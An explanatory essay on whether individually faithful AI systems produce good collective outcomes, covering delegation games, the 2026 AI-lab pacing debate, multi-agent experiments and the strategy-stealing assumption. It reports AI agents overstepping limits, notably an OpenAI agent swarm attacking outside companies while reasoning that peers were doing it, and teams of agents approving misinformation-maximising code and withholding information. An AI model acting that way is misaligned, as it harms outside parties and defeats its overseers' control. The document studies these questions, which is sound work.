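H. Scott Gordon had made a more exact argument 14 years earlier in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954). He traced most talk of "overexploitation" in fishing to the fact that the sea yields no *rent*, the income left after all costs. Suppose a boat costs 4 a day to run, and when n boats go out, each lands fish worth 20 − n. Their total profit is n(16 − n), which peaks at 64 with 8 boats. But a ninth boat would still land fish worth 11 at a cost of 4, so somebody will send one. Boats keep joining until there are 16, when each lands fish worth only the 4 it costs to run and nobody makes a profit, even though there may still be plenty of fish.

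Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Gordon and another economist, Anthony Scott, are usually credited with first stating the theory, although Hardin mentions neither. The two versions differ on the cause. Hardin blamed freedom in a world of limited size. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, replies that the problem arises because nobody has the right to keep others out, and that even two fishers can waste money racing each other to the best spot. Karpoff prefers to assign rights and let people trade them, while Hardin wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented a third possibility, in which communities governed their commons themselves.

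Hardin accepted private property as a remedy for overgrazing. He thought it worked badly for pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out, because nobody can readily fence the air. Nobody can divide a society's ability to control its future into private property either, so delegation looks more like pollution than overgrazing.

### One hundred firms

Suppose that each of 100 firms must decide whether to hand AI a set of decisions that people now review. A firm that delegates gains 3 units. Its choice also reduces the firms' collective ability to steer, a loss of 10 units shared equally, so each firm loses 0.1.

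The loss could spread from firm to firm through a decline in training. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will take over the work. A hospital that wanted to keep using human schedulers would then struggle to find any, because other hospitals had stopped training them.

If k firms delegate, each of them gets 3 − 0.1k and each of the others gets −0.1k. A single firm therefore faces these results:

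| Other firms that delegate | This firm delegates | This firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 50 | −2.1 | −5 |
| 99 | −7 | −9.9 |

Delegating is better by 2.9 in every row. So all 100 firms delegate and each ends at −7, although each would have had 0 if none of them had done it. More generally, with n firms, a private gain g and a total loss L from each delegation, the problem arises when

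L/n < g < L

No firm would want to delegate if g were below L/n, and delegation would benefit the firms as a group if g were above L.

While fewer than 30 firms have delegated, those firms are better off than when none had, and only the holdouts have lost anything. An agreement not to delegate wouldn't need to include every firm. If 31 firms kept their human reviewers, each would give up a gain of 3 but avoid a loss of 3.1, whatever the other 69 did. But any one of the 31 could still gain 2.9 by breaking the agreement.

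The number of firms matters too. With only three, each would bear 3.33 of the damage it did, more than the 3 it gained, so none would delegate. That holds only if the firms bear the damage themselves. If 8 of the 10 fell on nurses, patients and other outsiders, the firms together would lose 2 and gain 3 from each delegation. They would then want to delegate, and an agreement among them would not protect the outsiders.

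Some of the private gain may also be temporary. Like Hammer Co.'s competitor with its robots, a firm that delegates may gain partly by taking business from firms that haven't. That part of the gain disappears once every firm has delegated. If the entire gain of 3 came from rivals, each of the 100 firms would end at −10, just as Gordon's fishers end with nothing, although the firms' customers might enjoy lower prices.

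These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. People also disagree about whether delegation causes a loss or a gain. If handing decisions to aligned AI increases people's effective control, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests it could, then delegation benefits everyone and the firms have no problem to solve.

### What better advice changes

Suppose every firm has a faithful AI adviser that can predict from the table above that all 100 firms will end at −7, and can act within seconds. If each owner cares only about their own firm's results, the advisers will still recommend delegating, because that leaves a firm 2.9 better off whatever the others do. The firms will then reach −7 sooner than they would without advisers, even though every owner has the forecast.

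People have been in this position without AI. Karpoff quotes a 1919 report on salmon canning in Alaska by two US government biologists. They wrote that a canner who spared some fish for spawning only left them for competitors to catch, so he couldn't protect even his own interests, assuming he recognized them. Hardin similarly began his essay with the nuclear arms race as an example of a problem with "no technical solution".

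An AI adviser could make a difference if its owner cared about other firms' losses. A firm that delegates does a total of 9.9 in damage to the other 99 firms. If its owner minded their losses even 30 percent as much as the firm's own, not delegating would be the better choice, and a faithful AI would hold back. But owners differ in how much they care. Hardin thought that voluntary taxes would favor people without a conscience, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to delegate to be displaced by those who don't. AIs could also change the payoffs by negotiating an agreement with penalties or by finding a less damaging way to delegate, though not just by calculating the payoffs more precisely. Researchers have started to test how AI agents play commons games in the laboratory.

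In a *coordination game*, good advice can be enough to get everyone to a better outcome. Suppose that delegating gives a firm a payoff of 3 and harms nobody, while keeping human staff gives it 5 if at least 60 other firms do the same, because only then will colleges keep training people, and 0 otherwise. If all the firms have delegated, none can gain by rehiring alone, so they can be stuck at 3 each. But if every firm's AI recommends rehiring on the same day, and every firm knows this, each does best by following the advice. No enforcement is needed, because a firm that kept delegating would get 3 instead of 5.

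### Outcomes that nobody chose

Bad collective results can also arise without a conflict between private gain and shared loss. The economist Thomas Schelling described an example in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). In his model, two groups of people are scattered over a grid with some empty squares. Everyone is content if at least a third of their neighbors belong to their own group, and anyone who isn't moves to a square where this is true. Each move changes the mix of neighbors in both areas, which can make others want to move. When the moving stops, the groups usually live in largely separate blocks, far more segregated than anyone required.

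Yet everyone is now content, so nobody has lost anything by the model's only standard. A mixed city would have suited them equally well. If the two groups alternated like the squares of a chessboard, anyone away from the edge would share a group with four of their eight neighbors and have no reason to move. AIs that each found their owner an acceptable home would produce the segregated city faster. If the owners also cared about living in a mixed city, their AIs could work toward the chessboard pattern, and nobody would want to leave once it was reached.

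The US stock market's "flash crash" on May 6, 2010, was a faster example. According to a report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

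At 2:45 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. But falling prices had also made many share traders' automated systems pause, and some of these traders withdrew from the market. In the minutes that followed, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. By about 3:00 most share prices were back near their earlier levels. US authorities later said that a London trader's fake orders had also contributed.

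The fund gained nothing from selling into a collapse that its own program was making worse. A faithful AI that understood the fund's goals would probably have slowed its selling when prices dropped, so a better adviser could have removed part of the problem. The buyers' retreat is closer to Hardin's pasture, because each firm protected itself by withdrawing, which made the market a little thinner for the rest.

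### AI companies and the pace of development

In 2026 the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether they faced a commons problem themselves. A company that builds stronger models sooner wins customers, while some of the risk falls on everyone else. This example concerns developing AI rather than delegating to it, and some of the incidents behind the debate involved AIs that disobeyed. But people run these companies, and the companies would still compete if every model were obedient.

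In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). By June, Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A day earlier, OpenAI had said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

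In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that soon had more than 1,200 signatures. It says that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player form of the delegation game.

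Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
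2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second and third need other parties.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump vowed on September 29 never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and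 outside auditors.

Both companies addressed the subject again on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require audits and limit the use of AI to build its successors. Under the proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own 14-day waiting period.

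Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also said that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. They want the companies to agree on the standards. But they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. In the game with 100 firms, each firm would still gain 2.9 by cheating on such an agreement.

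### Competition or disagreement

The companies describe a commons problem when they say they want to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone. But some of what they say and do fits a coordination game better. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A firm in the delegation game would go ahead even if the other 99 had verifiably stopped. If the company means what it says, it needs assurance about the others, and outside evaluators could provide much of that. But the promise is easy to make while nobody expects the others to stop.

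The delegation game also predicts that no firm will hold back by itself, yet Anthropic delayed a model and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Few developers are at the frontier, so each may bear a large share of any disaster it causes, like the firms in the three-firm case. Caution can also bring private rewards, which lower g, the private gain from going ahead. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top".

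How much it lowers g is unclear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), although one morning's price is weak evidence. The restraint was also limited, since smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026), and its 14-day wait was far shorter than the one it wants the law to require. One would expect about that gap from a company that can be a little cautious alone, but can be more cautious only if its rivals have to be too.

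Law and politics may also hold the companies back. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter competitors from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think voluntary pauses by the industry can't stop governments from seeing AI as a route to military dominance. If they are right, states are the important players, and an agreement among companies alone would leave out the most important participants.

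Disagreement about the risk could explain much of the rest. Someone who thinks L is small, as Zuckerberg may, sees little shared loss to prevent and would oppose a slowdown even if it bound everyone equally. Others think L is enormous. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to go slightly slower when he ought to stop. Amodei considers a full pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. To that extent, Anthropic isn't trapped, because it is doing what its chief executive thinks best.

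One way to separate the explanations is to ask each company what it would choose if its choice bound all the others. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei said yes, competition would explain why Anthropic keeps going. If he said no, as thezvi expects, competition would explain only why Anthropic isn't moving as slowly as his proposed law would require.

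## Experiments on groups of individually aligned AI agents

Researchers can put AI agents into simulated companies, markets and fisheries, change one condition at a time and watch what the group does, whereas nobody can rerun the real rivalry between AI companies under different rules. Most of the agents in these experiments are copies of a language model such as Claude or GPT, each with its own role or stake.

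### Teams with a shared goal

An AI that behaves well alone may behave worse as part of a team. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

In one setting, AI agents acted as managers, specialists and interns at a consultancy, emailing one another and writing a proposal for a client. The ten scenarios drew on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted more profit, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other setting, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents, who approved each other's work. One program had to recommend news articles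 that would get many views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. Another had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

In both settings, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, "ethics" meant following the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. In a sample of 74 proposals, an AI grader gave single agents an average of 0.85 out of 1 and teams 0.42. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave them 0.72 and 0.38. Single agents refused jobs more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference in scores.

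The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers split up the task, and agents with a narrow piece of it, such as a financial projection, didn't consider whether the whole plan was right. Second, agents with broader roles emailed their concerns to colleagues, who ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers didn't help much either. One coding agent devised a strategy that recommended as much misinformation as possible, and its reviewer approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

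The results depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy and almost vanished in the sepsis task, but it stayed the same in the news task. GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios. Shen and colleagues claim only that individually aligned agents do not form an aligned group "by default", and the Opus 4.5 results suggest that training can sometimes change this.

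The teams may have been faithful to their clients, who asked for profit and got plans that promised more of it, but they lost the developer's values. In the nurse's city, the insurer might be delighted with such a team, but the hospital might not be if its director wanted cheaper sepsis care and assumed that nobody would save money by missing cases.

### Pressure from the majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied agents with no task. In a typical simulation, 50 copies of one model each supported one of two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what the others supported, and asked for its own choice. They tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

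Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting opinion B. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent chose A was close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning toward A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent picks A about 60 percent of the time in an evenly divided group, but less than 3 percent of the time when everyone else supports B. So a group whose members all lean slightly toward A can stay stuck on B. For β = 2, this can happen if h is below about 0.27. Agents with a stronger leaning drift back to A.

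For more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, groups of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on an opinion they would not have chosen from an even split. For example, evenly split groups chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when 90 percent of the agents started with the second opinion, nearly every group settled on it. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always chose renewables, whatever the starting split. Temporary pressure could also have a lasting effect. When the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their answer on the first pair, the original 50 switched opinions and did not switch back after the 35 were removed.

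"Misaligned" here means only that a group settles on something its members individually lean against. If everyone has a faithful AI, the simplest version of this problem can't arise, because an AI that gave the majority's opinion instead of the nurse's would not be faithful to her. But agents may also conform in their actions. During the July attack on outside companies, one of OpenAI's agents recognized that the hacking went beyond its task. It then reasoned, in a passage that Großmann quotes, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

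### Selection against sharing

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) tested whether agents could keep one another aligned without human control. In his simulation, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna ran 100 farms for 100 rounds. Half grew barley and half grew hops, and a farm had to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm then chose how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

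Each round, 40 farms closed, and the farms that had invested most were the most likely to take over the vacant places. A new farm inherited its parent's "constitution", a short list of written principles. The agents also revised their constitutions every round, and each agent had a 25 percent chance of having to write one principle from scratch, based only on the latest round.

Chassang ran the simulation ten times with each of four starting constitutions:

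| Starting constitution | Share of beer going to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist: give humans at least half | 14% | 99% |
| Enforcer: also refuse partners who don't commit to giving 40% | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer: also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic: like the norm enforcer, but less strict when sharing is rare | 33% | 77% |

These shares are averages over all 100 rounds, during which the humans' share fell steeply. Under the first three constitutions, humans got only about 6 percent of the beer in the last 20 rounds. Generous farms had less to invest, so they lost ground to farms that kept more. Enforcement delayed this by leaving selfish farms short of partners, but it works only while enforcers are numerous. If enforcers give away half their beer and trade only among themselves, selfish farms grow faster than enforcers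 once more than a third of the farms are selfish. The pragmatic farms did best, but their sharing declined too.

Chassang's farms were aligned only at the start, because the simulation kept rewriting their principles. AIs that stayed faithful would not drift like this, but the same selection could act on their owners. If generous owners' firms grow more slowly, owners who keep everything will end up controlling the economy, even though every AI in it may have been faithful throughout. We can't infer from the simulation how long that would take, because Chassang chose high rates of closure and rewriting to speed up the process.

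### Capability and shared resources

Results from 2024 suggested that AI agents might get better at sharing resources simply by becoming more capable. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a fishery and can discuss how much to take. Each run has five agents, all using the same model (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). Only the most powerful models kept the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Most failures happened because agents didn't think through the long-term effects of overuse, a mistake that better models might avoid.

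*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) then tested reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of a *public goods game*. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60 percent, and the members shared it equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, although the group as a whole gained. Agents could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another.

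Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people did in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and 69 percent of its contributions were of 5 tokens or fewer. None of the four non-reasoning models ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect within a single model. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 percent of one-round games when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it first reasoned through 15 steps.

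More reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest, although the second figure comes from a single run. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes earlier work on common-pool games, in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences used the pool more sustainably than short-sighted ones.

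One explanation is that reasoning makes agents respond more to incentives. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) therefore predicts that reasoning models will defect more in games that reward defection and cooperate more in games that reward cooperation. Some newer results fit this explanation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones, and took more account of the partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did.

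If that is right, free-riding in these games is not a failure of alignment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, but an agent whose owner cared only about tokens should often contribute nothing, just as the AI advisers to the 100 firms would recommend delegating.

The explanation doesn't cover every result. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told eight models to maximize the group's revenue in a setting where helping others carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. These agents failed to do what the researchers asked, so their results are better evidence of how hard it is to make AIs faithful than of what faithful AIs would do.

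Agents can also waste a resource without being selfish or disobedient. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received correct information about a service but had no common plan, and they left part of its capacity unused. One difficulty is that identical agents respond to the same information with the same probabilities. Suppose 100 people's AIs must choose between two clinics that can each see 50 patients. If every AI tosses a coin, an average of about 4 patients will find their clinic full. If the AIs all choose the clinic with slightly better reviews, 50 patients will. An AI can't solve this by serving its owner more faithfully, because the AIs need a way to divide themselves between the clinics, especially if most of them run on the same few models.

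Even a group that can talk and vote may not act on a good idea. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim by letting five agents write rules for their fishery as short programs and vote on them. In the hardest version, the fishery can't feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would remove some members to save the rest, but almost never passed them. People facing the same choice might vote the same way, and it isn't clear that they would be wrong.

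### Agents with separate users

The experiment closest to a world of personal AIs is in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It simulated 512 users, each of whom picked one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either collective or selfish. The model turned this instruction into a strategy and wrote it as a program, which then played the games. After each set of games, users tended to copy the model and attitude of users who had earned more.

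They played three games of 20 rounds each: paying for a public good, preventing a disaster that only enough contributors could avert, and harvesting a common pool. After 2,000 generations of copying, total earnings on a scale from the worst possible (0) to the best possible (100) were:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 57 | 23 |
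| Common pool | 91 | 15 |

In the groups of 64, at least four in five users ended up choosing "selfish". Larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute. The game doubled each unit a player put into the public good and split the result equally among the group, so contributors got back half of what they put in when the group had 4 members but only 3 percent when it had 64. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperative users, whose high earnings encourage others to copy them.

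The programs mostly reflected what users had asked for. When every user chose "collective", Claude's and GPT's programs managed the common pool well at every group size, and results worsened as the share of selfish users rose. Gemini's programs reached only about 50 in groups of 64, even when every user was collective. In the public goods game, Gemini did best when all users were selfish, because its "selfish" programs cooperated more readily than the other models'.

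This is evidence that agents can follow their users' instructions and still produce a result that is bad for nearly all of them. But the agents were anonymous and couldn't talk, so they couldn't make the agreements that a defender of personal AIs would expect. Willis and colleagues suggest communication and reputation as possible remedies. The models were also small and cheap, and ran at low reasoning effort.

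### A more direct test

None of these studies first established that its agents were fully aligned, and most gave the agents a developer's values or a shared goal instead of owners who disagreed. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic case. After an earthquake, AIs acting for a charity, two governments and a delivery company have to arrange medical aid. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep its costs down.

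A better experiment could have a hundred real people each own a firm in the delegation game and play for different amounts of real money. They would first rank the possible results for the whole group, so that researchers knew what they wanted beyond their own earnings. Each owner's AI would then play practice rounds against scripted opponents, and only AIs whose owners approved of nearly all their choices would go on to the main game. Owners would judge their AI's conduct again after the main game, before learning how the group had done.

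The same people would play the game under four conditions: making their own decisions, using AIs that couldn't communicate with each other, using AIs that could, and using AIs that could also make binding agreements. Partway through, the researchers would reveal that delegation did more damage than anyone had thought, and see whether the group could reverse course. Repeating the game with weaker and stronger models would show whether capability helped, and giving some owners much better AIs than others would show whose wishes prevailed.

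An experiment would show a small aggregation gap if owners approved of what their own AIs had done, but the group still reached a result that every owner ranked below another available one. The owners would lack collective control over the result even though each controlled their own AI. If the gap disappeared once the AIs could talk to each other, that would be good evidence for the view that faithful AIs will solve the problem. If it disappeared only with binding agreements, the next question would be who could enforce them outside the laboratory. A game that lasts an afternoon would still miss slower changes, such as owners no longer reading what their AIs send them.

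## Whether faithful AIs preserve each group's share of influence

Over decades, a group can lose influence simply because other groups gather money, land and computers faster. In the nurse's city, the insurer might grow until the council can't do much without its consent. One argument is that faithful AIs could prevent this, because each group's AI could copy any method of gathering resources that worked for another group.

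### Taylor's symmetry argument

Suppose that humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI with aims of its own controls 1 percent. Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* gives conditions under which the humans can expect to keep their 99 percent. In a *unit-sum game*, n players compete for shares of a fixed total:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

Taylor's game is also symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on what the players do, not on who they are. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group chooses its actions by the AI's method, then all 100 players are in the same position and expect the same share. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100 and the humans together expect 99/100. Actual shares may vary by luck, but the argument concerns only the average. More generally, Taylor proves that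 a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, if it knows how the others choose.

The 99 groups choose independently and don't have to cooperate with each other. Within each group, members need to work together only as well as the AI's members do. So if the argument works, everyone could keep their share of influence without any collective control.

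A majority that does act together can sometimes get far more than its share. In another of Taylor's games, players choose from a long list of options, and those who make the most common choice split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a randomly chosen option will take nearly everything. But being in the majority can also be a disadvantage. Suppose five people each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar to be divided among the smaller group. Two players who always pick different colors will together come out ahead, whatever the other three do. Two of the other three can do the same, but the last player will then always be in the larger group and have to pay.

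Taylor sees a difficulty in applying the theorem to the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. If a company grows rich by buying the only port on a coast, its rivals can't buy that port too. They would have to copy the company's way of finding such opportunities, and Taylor leaves open how they could do that.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) names the assumption behind this reasoning. Christiano assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size could do something similar and capture "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". *Flexible influence* means resources and power that people can decide how to use later, such as money in the bank but not a half-built cathedral. Christiano wants humans to have flexible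 influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

The name comes from John Nash's 1940s proof that the first player has a winning strategy in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if she had gone second. If the strategy required the cell she had already filled, she could play anywhere else, because an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Hex can't end in a draw, so the first player must have one. The proof doesn't work for chess, where having to make a move can ruin a good position.

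Hex and Taylor's game share little except symmetry, and the real world is less symmetric than either game. Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for his assumption, but he treats it as a plausible default and looks for ways it could fail.

If every AI is faithful, people don't have to compete with unaligned AIs. But the same reasoning applies to competition with any group whose aims the others dislike, such as a ruthless company or a fanatical sect. If the assumption held, a sect with 1 percent of the world's resources could expect to have about 1 percent a century later, however ruthless it was.

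How much influence each group keeps depends on what it had at the start. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies a version of the argument to income. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, so the human share of income stays constant. But the paper concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and it expects economic power to become far more concentrated. The nurse's influence comes mostly from her work. Her AI might invest her savings as skillfully as the insurer's AI invests the company's reserves, but that won't restore the value of her labor. Most people could therefore end up with almost no influence even if humanity as a whole kept 99 percent of it.

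### Advantages that others can't copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might not be able to align AI at all. The premise that everyone has a faithful AI rules this out, but several of the others remain.

A group can gain by threatening to destroy things that others value. Christiano imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and threatens to release an engineered plague, which would hurt humans but not the AI. If all the principals are human, they are about equally vulnerable to plague, but some mind dying less than others. In a comment under the essay, Lukas Finnveden points out that Taylor's theorem can't cover threats, because the total in her game is fixed and a threat puts the total at risk. The outcome of such threats depends on how the parties bargain.

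A group might also get ahead by taking risks with everyone's survival. Christiano didn't think this mattered much, because it seemed to him much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, replied that some people do want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AIs to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. Others can copy their weapons, but these are of little use to someone who wants the world to survive. Giving everyone a faithful AI doesn't remove this problem, and it gives people who want extinction competent help.

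Less extreme groups can gain by letting others pay for safety. Finnveden notes that a small group has less reason to help reduce a risk that everyone faces, although it benefits as much as a large group does. While the large groups pay, the small one can invest and increase its share. The incentive is the same as in the delegation game with 100 firms.

Some aims also make it easier to cooperate. A thousand shareholders who all want a higher share price can probably agree on a plan much faster than a thousand nurses with different ideas of good care. AIs could speed up both discussions without making them equally easy. Institutions can have a similar advantage if large organizations work best when they pursue short-term figures that are easy to measure. Christiano worried less about this in 2019, partly because he thought companies used most of their influence to provide wages and dividends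 for people. But he added that he would be more concerned if AI alignment were not a problem, as this section assumes. If AI then replaced its employees, a company would mainly serve its shareholders.

Persuasion is a danger even to someone with a perfectly faithful AI. Christiano observes that if an AI does "whatever Paul wants", a rival can redirect its efforts by changing what Paul wants. The nurse's AI could screen her messages and warn her about manipulation, but to be entirely safe she would have to give up some contact with other people. Some values may also be easier to argue for than others, whether or not they are better.

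The last item on the list is spending on the present. Suppose an AI with 1 percent of all resources invests everything, while humans with 99 percent invest a tenth and spend the rest on living well. If all investments grow at the same rate, the AI's eventual share is

1 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 1 / 10.9 ≈ 9%

The AI therefore gets nine times its original share without outwitting anybody. Even if every AI were faithful, a trust fund that never spent anything could do the same. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, because people who care less about the distant future start with less influence over it. But it is a one-time advantage only if people stop spending from what they have set aside. If the humans spent a tenth of their holdings every decade and the AI spent nothing, the AI would overtake them after about 440 years.

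Wei Dai found Christiano's answer "too glib", because people might wish, after thinking it over, that they had cared more about the future. Christiano replied that he did worry about people who don't understand or care about the long term, and about AI giving them new ways to spoil it. A faithful AI can bring up the long term with its owner, but if she still prefers to spend the money, it will help her do so.

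In a poll on the forum where the essay appeared, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption was close enough to the truth to act on. Their median answer was 28 percent, and only four answered above 50 percent. The poll didn't ask them to suppose that AI alignment had been solved, so their doubts may have been largely about alignment.

### Keeping up with a better strategist

Wei Dai's main objection was that an AI can't both follow a human's lead and compete with an AI that doesn't. The aligned AIs that Christiano had in mind are *corrigible*, which roughly means they keep their owners informed and let their owners correct them or shut them down. They serve their owners' short-term preferences and leave long-term plans to the humans. Wei Dai argued that people make many kinds of mistakes about what will help them in the long run, so an AI that defers to their judgment will lose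 to one that plans for its goal with superhuman skill.

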